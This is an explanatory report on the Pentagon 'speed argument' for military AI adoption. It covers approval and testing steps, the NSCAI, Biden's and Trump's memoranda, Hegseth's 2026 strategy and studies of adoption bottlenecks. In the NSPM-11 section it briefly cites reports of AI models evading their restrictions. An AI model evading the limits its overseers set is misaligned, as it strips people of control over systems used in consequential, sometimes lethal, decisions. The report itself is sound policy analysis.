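# The Pentagon argument that slow AI adoption is the greater national security risk

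## How does the Pentagon approve AI, and who says it is too slow?

The speed argument is the claim that adopting military AI too slowly is a greater danger to the United States than deploying it with flaws. American defence officials, government commissions and technology firms have made this argument since the late 2010s, nearly always warning that China will not slow its own adoption. Much of their complaint is about the approvals software needs before soldiers may use it. The Pentagon is the usual name for the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

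In this debate, adoption means that military units or staff regularly use an AI system, not just that someone has invented or bought it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the first few units that use it to the whole force. Much of the resistance to the argument for faster adoption comes from safety advocates, who want proof that an AI system is reliable and controllable before anyone trusts it with a serious task.

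### From purchase to use

Suppose a small company has written a program that scans drone video, marks vehicles and ranks them for an analyst at an Army headquarters. The approval steps overlap in practice, but someone can reject the program at nearly every one.

Approval begins with a requirement, a written statement that units need a certain kind of product. If the Army's staff decline to write one, a company has no official need to cite when selling its product. Where a need cuts across the services, a panel of senior officers called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council may also review it. The council is established by statute, but the elaborate paperwork process beneath it was department policy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that process abolished in an August 2025 memorandum.

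The next requirement is a budget line, which no memorandum can produce. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not appropriated. The House and Senate armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorizes spending. The two chambers' appropriations committees write the separate bill that supplies the money, so a programme can be authorized and still get no funding. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's spending and generally bars new programmes. Fiscal year 2025 was the first that the military spent entirely under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A new video tool with no line in the old budget could have been held up for that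 whole year, even if its testers thought well of it.

A contracting officer then has to sign the deal. It may be an ordinary contract under the federal purchasing rules, an "other transaction" (a looser agreement that Congress permits, mainly for prototypes) or a subcontract under a larger firm. Outsiders cannot always tell which type it is. Lawfare noted that OpenAI did not identify the type when it announced its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Congress sets the rules on competition by law, and a losing bidder can invoke them by protesting to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A protest usually freezes an ordinary contract for up to 100 days. The department sets other terms itself, including the clause allowing "any lawful use" of a vendor's model that Hegseth ordered into AI contracts in January 2026.

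The program needs an authorization to operate, the formal security approval, before it may run on a military network. A designated official examines how the software might expose the network and either accepts the remaining risk in writing or refuses. The official does not judge whether the program can tell a tractor from a missile launcher. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, stress that this security check is separate from capability evaluation, which establishes whether the system does what its vendor claims and how it fails. They would speed up the security check without changing capability evaluation.

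An AI system may need more than one authorization. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that in the Army, approval on the main network does not carry over to devices in the field, and each setting needs its own assessment. Reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's approval, should reduce some of this repetition, and Congress has written it into law. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to secure their systems, but the department designs most of the forms and checks it uses to do so.

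Testing and evaluation determines, before and after fielding, whether a system performs as required and how it fails. The office buying the tool tests it first, often with the vendor. A separate Army command can then try it with ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, sits above the services' testers and independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work in such conditions. For major weapon programmes, statute requires the director to approve the operational test plan and to report the results before full-rate production begins. The director cannot veto the purchase after that, so a secretary can buy a system despite a damning report, though Congress will also have seen the report.

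A modest video tool might never reach DOT&E, which follows only the programmes on its oversight list. The detailed test rules for AI are policy. Under one of them, in a 2024 DOT&E manual that Courtney describes, government testers are to use data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. Good test results contribute to assurance, which is evidence that a system is reliable, secure and controllable enough for a given use. Each service decides how much evidence is enough, and Courtney found that a certificate from Air Force testers carries no formal weight with Navy testers.

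Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new weapon against the law of war. A program that ranks vehicles for a human analyst is not obviously a weapon, but it plainly becomes part of one when connected to a missile that picks and strikes targets without further human action. It then falls under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Under the 2023 version, a group of senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that approval for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, reminded Hegseth in a letter that such weapons must also function as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination.

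How often this review stops anything is hard to say, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about it, in the words of DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive's scope is also unsettled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* raises the possibility of treating the whole software-run sequence, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring the video tool under the directive. Even if the directive doesn't cover the tool, a lawyer may still block its individual suggestions, because targeting doctrine calls for a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

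Training has the weakest gatekeeper, usually a commander who can keep people off a tool until they have learned to use it. The rules are mostly new, and most are policy rather than law. A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires Pentagon offices to teach their developers the common flaws of AI-written code (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It also requires the offices to verify an AI tool's performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Congress has legislated a little as well, adding AI to the military's mandatory cybersecurity training through the 2026 NDAA.

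The last step is fielding, when the headquarters has the program and its analysts may or may not use it. The Army has adopted the program only when the analysts rely on it in their ordinary work. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators bypass systems they distrust, and no approval from further up the chain prevents that.

### What the Pentagon can waive

A secretary can set aside the department's own rules, but can set aside an act of Congress only if the act allows it. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued by the Department of War (2026) in January, observes this limit. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that may waive "non-statutory requirements". Other obstacles go to the deputy secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the speech in which Hegseth launched the effort.

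The board can shorten the security approval, reduce the testing of a small programme and relax the rules on training, but it cannot create a budget line, dismiss a rival's protest or excuse a major weapon from its operational test report. For the video tool, this means that the delays that come from Congress remain, while several of the checks for faults become optional. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary on procurement law, objects that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Not every critic of the strategy objects to the waivers. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon cannot properly evaluate what it now fields, but they still call the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue.

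One official oversees both the Pentagon office that promotes AI and the board that waives the rules on it. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI adoption in the Pentagon. Its projects include GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial chatbots, and the Maven Smart System, which detects objects in sensor data much as the imaginary tool does. In *On Science and Technology Posture*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael (2026) said that CDAO now falls under him as under secretary for research and engineering. The strategy puts the Barrier Removal Board under him too. DOT&E is outside his chain of command and must submit its reports to Congress as well as to the secretary.

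Policy can change quickly in either direction. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 NDAA that would write the directive's review process into law, so that no secretary could waive it on his own authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of that text to a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

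### Who presses the speed argument

Congress is also among those who say the Pentagon is too slow. The armed services committees have spent several years giving it faster ways to buy, and they suspect it of not using them. One provision in this year's bills would limit officials' travel money until the secretary reports progress on a faster way to buy software (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

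In 2018, Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the body that did the most to shape the argument as it is now made. Several of its 15 members came from large technology companies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense under Barack Obama, was vice chair. The commission's final report of March 2021 called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. Work warned that the military could lose its technical edge within a decade. Schmidt thought the United States was ahead and China was catching up, a milder view than the slogans that followed. The commission also asked for more oversight of government AI, and its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote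 in the NSCAI's *Final Report* of a responsibility to use AI "guided by democratic principles".

When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit led by Bajraktari, to continue the work. It wants the country to organize itself to win a long technology contest with China, including in military AI.

Schmidt had earlier been the first chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that the Pentagon set up in 2016. In a 2019 study of military software, the board urged the department to manage its programmes by speed and cycle time. It also proposed the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 but left out of the January 2026 strategy, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out. Hegseth merged the board with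 an older science panel that month, promising "speed and clarity" in the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). Because Schmidt led or founded three of these bodies, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected bodies would be.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set up a Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption. Its chairs were Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, and Deborah Lee James, Air Force secretary under Obama. The commission argued that America is good enough at inventing technology but bad at adopting it. Its recommendations, published in 2023 and 2024, mostly concerned budgeting and management, such as having fewer and broader budget lines and giving officials authority over whole portfolios of programmes.

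Defence technology firms such as Palantir and Anduril want the Pentagon to buy finished commercial products instead of paying contractors to develop its own, and they would profit from the change. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for violating a statute that required it to consider commercial software, and won. The case shows that laws can also speed up adoption.

Officials from both parties have made this argument. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under Joe Biden, launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, citing China as the reason. Michael now tells Congress that American security depends on the ability to "out-pace" adversaries. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy in Biden's Pentagon, found more continuity than change between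 the two presidents' AI memoranda. Horowitz doubted whether anyone would trust the Trump administration to carry out the parts about responsibility.

The best-known individual case is Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the Air Force, who announced his resignation on 2 September 2021. A month later he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". The remark spread under headlines such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Chaillan objected in a post, reproduced in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), that he had never said the country had lost, only that it would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up.

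In the interview, Chaillan blamed long debates over AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, among other things. His resignation letter had focused on more ordinary problems. Shrinking support for technology to link the services' command systems finally led him to resign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief Software Officer*. The letter also complained of "laggards" and "continuous and exhausting fights" for funding, as quoted in TFiR's *Air Force Chief Software Officer Nicolas Chaillan Resigns*. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, invited him in to talk it over.

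## What does the argument claim?

Advocates seldom set out the speed argument from start to finish. A speech may contain only the warning about China, and a strategy only the order to hurry. Put together from the main official texts, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which military has the advantage.
2. The advantage will go to whoever adopts AI first, or most widely.
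3. China is adopting military AI fast.
4. American delay comes mainly from bureaucracy that the government could remove.
5. The military can fix an AI system's flaws while using it.

Therefore, adopting AI slowly is a greater risk to the United States than fielding it with flaws.

All five premises are factual claims, but some are easier to test than others. Researchers can study how fast China is adopting AI today and count the months an American programme waits for approval, but nobody can fully test a forecast about who would win an AI-enabled war until one happens. Whether the military can fix flaws while a system is in use depends on the flaw. A developer can correct a chatbot that garbles meeting notes before it does much harm, but a software update cannot undo a strike on the wrong building.

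The conclusion also depends on a value judgment. Someone has to weigh a higher chance of losing a future war that may never come against the harm that faulty systems may do this year. These risks fall on partly different people, since defeat would hurt the whole country while a targeting error kills the soldiers or civilians who happen to be there. Two officials could agree on every factual premise and still disagree about fielding a tool that mistakes one tractor in fifty for a missile launcher.

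The premise about bureaucracy also supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. If paperwork causes most of the delay, the Pentagon can speed up by cutting paperwork, without accepting worse systems. Going faster reduces safety only if it cuts into the time needed to find and fix faults. The phrase "first, or most widely" raises a similar problem because it joins two different goals. Early fielding helps win a race to be first, but wide use depends on thousands of people trusting a tool enough to rely on it.

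The argument has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, the military should adopt AI faster while keeping or improving its checks. In the strong version, it should adopt AI faster even if that means fielding systems with flaws that it knows about or has not looked for. The strong version assumes that the military can fix flaws in systems already in use and that early failures do less harm than slow adoption. The weak version largely does not need these assumptions. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is close to the weak version. It warns that overrating AI leads to overconfidence and that underrating it could give faster adversaries the advantage, and recommends independent vetting and phased deployment.

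### The NSCAI's version

The NSCAI stated most of the premises in the summary of its 2021 report. It said AI would matter so much in war because human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own. It thought that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, and that advances in AI brought "significant first-mover advantages". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that China was already "an AI peer in many areas".

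The commission departed from the usual argument about the cause of the delay. It wanted more agile buying, budgeting and oversight, but Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled people as "the single greatest inhibitor". A secretary cannot fix that shortage by waiving paperwork, so the commission proposed a new academy and a civilian reserve of technologists. Its goal of being "AI-ready" by 2025 also largely concerned groundwork, such as shared digital infrastructure and a workforce that understood the technology. The summary set no date for fielding any particular weapon.

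The NSCAI's *Chapter 7* is about "justified confidence", a term from an international software standard. Under that standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for trusting it must be. The commissioners did not expect perfection and accepted that using AI often means taking some risk. But they warned that if systems routinely failed, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress would not pay for them. Commissioner Steve Chien called justified confidence "the critical issue" for widespread deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI*.

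According to the chapter, AI systems often fail at the limits of their abilities, those limits are hard to predict, and people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. The commissioners concluded that the usual test methods were inadequate and that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing, with better tools across the Pentagon and tests that continued as systems changed. They also wanted a senior official for responsible AI in every service. They did not want looser rules for weapons, because they thought the Pentagon's existing reviews, including those for autonomous weapons, could ensure safe and lawful systems.

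The NSCAI's position is a demanding form of the weak version. It treated unreliable AI as a cause of slow adoption, so its plan for faster adoption included more testing. It asked officials "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" but did not say how much testing would be enough.

### Memorandum 25

Joe Biden's administration made a similar case in October 2024 in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acted with "responsible speed". He gave a working group 210 days to recommend ways to buy AI faster "while maintaining appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks". He also told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems.

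Biden's national security adviser presented the memorandum to an audience of officers the same day. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, told them that America could have the best AI and still lose by not using it. He acknowledged that experts disagree about whether AI will keep improving quickly or soon level off. The case for adoption holds either way, because those who expect a plateau think that applying existing AI will matter most.

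Sullivan's less obvious claim was that safeguards speed up adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, citing early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Breaking Defense (2024) explained that officials who do not know what is allowed will hold back, while clear prohibitions leave them free to experiment with everything else. This is plausible for an officer unsure whether she may use a chatbot. But one railway analogy is weak evidence, and the reasoning supports clearer rules rather than more rules, since a long, vague rule would add to the uncertainty.

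The limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It required agencies to keep humans in the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It also barred AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike, unless trained staff oversaw the estimates and the system had been rigorously tested. The imaginary program that ranks vehicles in drone video would have come under this rule if it had also counted the people standing near each vehicle.

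Other uses counted as "high impact", broadly those in which an AI's output was a main basis for a decision that could endanger safety, rights or national security. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions or not use them, and had to reject any system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its remaining risks. The default was to wait when evidence was missing, although the framework allowed waivers, called for independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable" and left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

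### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth reversed that default. In the Department of War strategy of January 2026, he stated the strong version of the argument, writing that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". The aim of moving faster was hardly new, since this was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

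The six-page strategy contains no estimate of either risk. Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He never names China, and he describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries in integrating AI. He does not consider whether a country in the lead might have some time to spare for testing.

One of his main orders requires CDAO to agree on a schedule with vendors that lets the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do so becomes a "primary procurement criterion". The order does not oblige every unit to take every new model. But if government testers first see a model on the day of its release, they have at most a month under this schedule to learn how it behaves in military work.

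The Barrier Removal Board appears under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". In the same paragraph, Hegseth calls for an end to "blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and evaluation, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles, although the phrase "blockers to" testing could literally mean whatever prevents more testing. He also tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

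The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. They differ enormously in what a fault could do:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).
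- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled combat simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is about deterrence, and the strategy's one line on it promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- GenAI.mil is meant to reach three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

The strategy applies the same rule about accepting risk to all seven projects, even though a wrong answer on GenAI.mil may waste a clerk's time while an error by an agent in the kill chain can kill people.

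CDAO must also measure the projects' "deployment velocity" and cycle time, meaning how fast they field and update their systems. Hegseth said in his launch speech that these figures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department, according to Air University. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is only partly fair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of use and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on those. But he did not order a measure of how often a system is wrong, and measures of use can miss this because a unit can use a faulty tool heavily for months.

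Officials had 180 days to add the "any lawful use" clause to the Pentagon's AI contracts. Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under these terms, a vendor could insist only on limits set by law. It could not, for example, forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons if the law permitted that use. Biden's framework had required agencies to avoid some lawful uses because they were too risky.

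### What "imperfect alignment" means

The strategy uses the noun "alignment" once and never defines it. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reads Hegseth's sentence that way. CNAS (2026) called the strategy's urgency appropriate but argued that alignment would only become more important. If CNAS is right about the meaning, Hegseth was willing to field systems that may not do quite what their operators want. The same strategy also orders AI agents for the kill chain.

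Hegseth may have used "alignment" in the workplace sense of everyone agreeing on a plan, and meant only that the Pentagon should not wait for every office to agree. Elsewhere, the Department of War strategy uses "aligned" and "aligns" in roughly that sense, to describe policies that match one another. The disputed sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle time, which does not mention how models behave.

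Under a separate heading on responsible AI, Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he orders CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". Some people would call a model's political slant an alignment problem, but Hegseth refuses to tolerate it, so it can hardly be the imperfection he asks his staff to accept.

The technical meaning seems more likely, because some readers of a strategy about AI models would know the term, but the text does not make clear which meaning Hegseth intended. The answer may matter less than the attention to the phrase suggests, because the waivers and the 30-day schedule would put less-tested systems into use either way.

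### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, replaced Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. In the White House text, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors, whom he does not name, deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that Memorandum 25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

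NSPM-11 requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI adoption and make the most advanced models available "without delay", and also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If Hegseth meant alignment in the technical sense, the president demanded in June something that Hegseth had been ready to compromise on in January.

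Commentators disagreed about which half mattered more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The journal's staff noted that NSPM-11 keeps the older language on human accountability and civil liberties but removes several layers of pre-deployment review. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the language on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

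The published text partly supports this reading. It forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it has no rules like those on casualty estimates and nuclear decisions in Biden's framework. The loss of the nuclear rule does not by itself allow a machine to make nuclear decisions, since the NSCAI described human control of nuclear weapons as existing policy in 2021. Trump also ordered new governance rules and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could restore some of the limits.

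In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) saw the opposite, a "more cautious, custodial stance". He described the demand for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, as a departure from Trump's earlier guidance. He also cited an executive order of 2 June that sets up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced commercial models before release. According to Klare, several developments changed minds in the administration, including reports of AI models evading their restrictions and the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding software flaws.

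Much of the disagreement comes from what NSPM-11 is compared with. Small Wars Journal compares it with Biden's memorandum, which had more checks, while Klare compares it with Trump's 2025 statements, which had fewer. Both comparisons are sound, but some of Klare's evidence has little to do with military adoption. The order of 2 June concerns commercial releases, and the contract-termination clause he also cites restrains vendors more than commanders.

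Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls NSPM-11 "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. The staff of Small Wars Journal were warier of this design. They wrote that speed and accountability have historically traded off against each other, and that NSPM-11 assumes speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates".

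The deadlines fit that description, since agencies got the same 120 days to speed up purchases of new models and to submit standard methods for testing AI. If both happen in parallel, analysts could rely on the drone-video program's rankings while testers are still learning how it fails. That is safe only if someone finds the faults, and can fix them, before an analyst passes a bad ranking to a commander.

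## Is the Pentagon slow, and is safety review the cause?

Advocates of speed tend to claim both that the Pentagon adopts AI slowly and that caution is the reason. The first claim can be true without the second. The Pentagon is also slow at many things unrelated to AI. For example, the Army set out to replace its fitness test in 2013 and settled on a new one in June 2025, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026).

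### How slow is it?

Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the costliest weapon programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. GAO's 2025 figure was almost 12 years, up 18 months from the year before. GAO expects the average to rise further because some programmes are missing interim milestones without changing their delivery dates.

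These long waits are mostly for things like submarines, aircraft and satellites. GAO excluded the Pentagon's separate pathway for buying software from its review, so the average is a poor guide to how long an Army headquarters would wait for a program that ranks vehicles in drone video.

The Pentagon also has a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases, called the middle tier of acquisition, which programmes should complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with technology that was not ready. GAO found that some programmes reached the end with nothing troops could use. The lighter process did not make these programmes fast, because engineers still had to get the technology to work.

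The Pentagon's drone and AI projects have moved at very different speeds. SpektreWorks, a small American firm, won a contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed, and the military was flying it in combat less than a year later. Replicator, the Biden-era drone initiative, had promised thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds by then. Maven has been in development since 2017, but an intelligence official said its computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude reportedly raised that to 5,000. Steckler, who collected these cases, still thinks AI is far from changing how the military fights.

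A software vendor also has to wait for an authorization to operate, which a single tool may need several times, and for a contract. In 2011 a protest over the choice of vendors caused a six-month delay in an Army programme to protect helicopters from heat-seeking missiles, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018).

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer despite its buying process. He ranked contract law and procurement practice among the biggest obstacles to working with it, and the firms wanted flexible contracts and prompt awards. This supports the complaint about bureaucracy, but the evidence is about contracting, not safety checks.

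The claim that the Pentagon is slow is therefore well supported for major weapons. For AI contracts, the support comes more from testimony than from measured times. For AI already in use, the record is uneven.

### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler made the most thorough recent attempt to explain the slowness. He is a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI and a former Army aviation officer and Senate staffer. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence technology firms and universities. As a case study, he looked for anything that might keep the military from widely using autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest kinds of AI to field. He believes the findings also apply to software, although software is easier to build and spread.

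Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks but does not estimate how many months each one adds. He also does not sort them by whether a waiver could remove them, though readers can do so from his examples.

| Bottleneck | Kind of cause | What a major war would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Beyond any waiver | Bring money and talent, though the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | Other bureaucracy | Overcome it, after early resistance |
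| Bureaucratic processes | Other bureaucracy | Speed them up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Mostly beyond a waiver, since Congress controls the money | Remove most of them early |
| Industrial challenges | Beyond any waiver | Raise output, but leave costly labour and missing components |
| Testing and evaluation | Safety review | Shorten it, but keep a minimum standard |
| Integration into units | Beyond any waiver | Leave much of the difficulty in place |
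| Oversight of missions | Safety review, mostly after fielding | Speed up some approvals, but keep human authority over force |

Some of the delay has technical causes that the Barrier Removal Board could not fix even if it waived every rule it has power over. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone's small onboard computer perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army effort to supply trusted AI, said the service's training data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

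Industry is a bottleneck because China makes most of the world's drones and many of the parts. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons are not allowed to use Chinese components. The government could lift that restriction, but the drones would then depend on parts from the country they are most likely to be used against.

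Integration means teaching units to use a system and fitting it into how they fight. Replicator came with no new doctrine, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. During the 2024 fighting against the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update that no reviewer had blocked, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Even proven equipment takes time to integrate. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently.

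The political obstacles are largely about money. When Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, went to a House appropriations subcommittee to discuss funding for his new office, its members wanted a line-by-line account of a budget he had hoped to experiment with. He left feeling he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". Budget cycles also lock in bad choices. According to the website Legis1, GAO has found that officials must secure long-term money for a weapon before they fully understand what they need, which gives them a reason to sign large contracts early. Congress can also keep old equipment in service. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and put the money into a better one, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it.

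**Other bureaucracy.** Steckler's main example is the Replicator drone program. To avoid new bureaucracy, it was given no budget line of its own, so its managers depended on money from the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of service officers chose the drones. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Officials did not include safety review among the reasons they gave Steckler for the shortfall. He thinks the Switchblade had too little early testing, which left it unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine.

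Steckler's example of cultural inertia doesn't fit either side's argument well. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which could not take off quickly enough or fly in the same weather. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army kept the programme until 2025 anyway, partly because officers who reported success did better than officers who reported problems. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army honoured in 2021 in part for its commitment to the pairing. An organization like this can not only adopt systems too slowly but also keep fielding them long after their users have given up on them.

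**Safety review.** Testing can be slow and expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, but the estimate doesn't measure how much development time it takes.

The oversight bottleneck is different because most of it comes after adoption. Pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits slow missions flown by aircraft already in service, so they are relevant to how the military fights but only loosely to how fast it should adopt AI.

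Some of the sorting is debatable. Steckler mentions cybersecurity and airworthiness checks under bureaucracy, although both protect people from faulty systems. Counting them as safety would still leave data, parts, training and budgets outside the safety group.

### Modernize or eliminate?

Steckler wants the military to accept more risk in some places by investing in small firms that may fail, dropping disappointing products quickly and letting troops experiment. He thinks a cheap drone with a narrow job may need only a trial by its users.

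He says the Pentagon should modernize testing and oversight in general, not eliminate them. Like the NSCAI, he expects troops either to reject equipment that is not ready or to use it and take the risk. He would hire specialists to attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by fooling their sensors or corrupting their training data. He also wants more simulated and live test sites, minimum standards for how systems work together, and anonymous channels through which troops can report failures.

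The Pentagon takes a similar approach to its own software in an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Harper reported that the instruction encourages offices to reuse one another's code and to write more code with AI. But a person must approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety or security, and developers remain accountable for the result.

### What delayed 115 weapons

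The closest thing to a count of causes comes from the testers themselves. For DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), the office studied 115 programmes that had slipped by about six months or more and recorded each cause that contributed:

- Testing uncovered a performance problem in 87 programmes.
- Funding, scheduling or management went wrong in 72.
- Manufacturing, software development or integration caused trouble in 61.
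- Difficulty in carrying out the tests contributed in 26.

The figures add up to more than 115 because most programmes had several causes of delay. Difficulty in carrying out tests was the least common cause, affecting 23 percent of programmes, and DOT&E never found it to be the only one. The later edition shows a similar pattern for the Army, where difficulty in carrying out tests contributed to delay in 4 of 39 programmes and problems found by testing contributed in 31.

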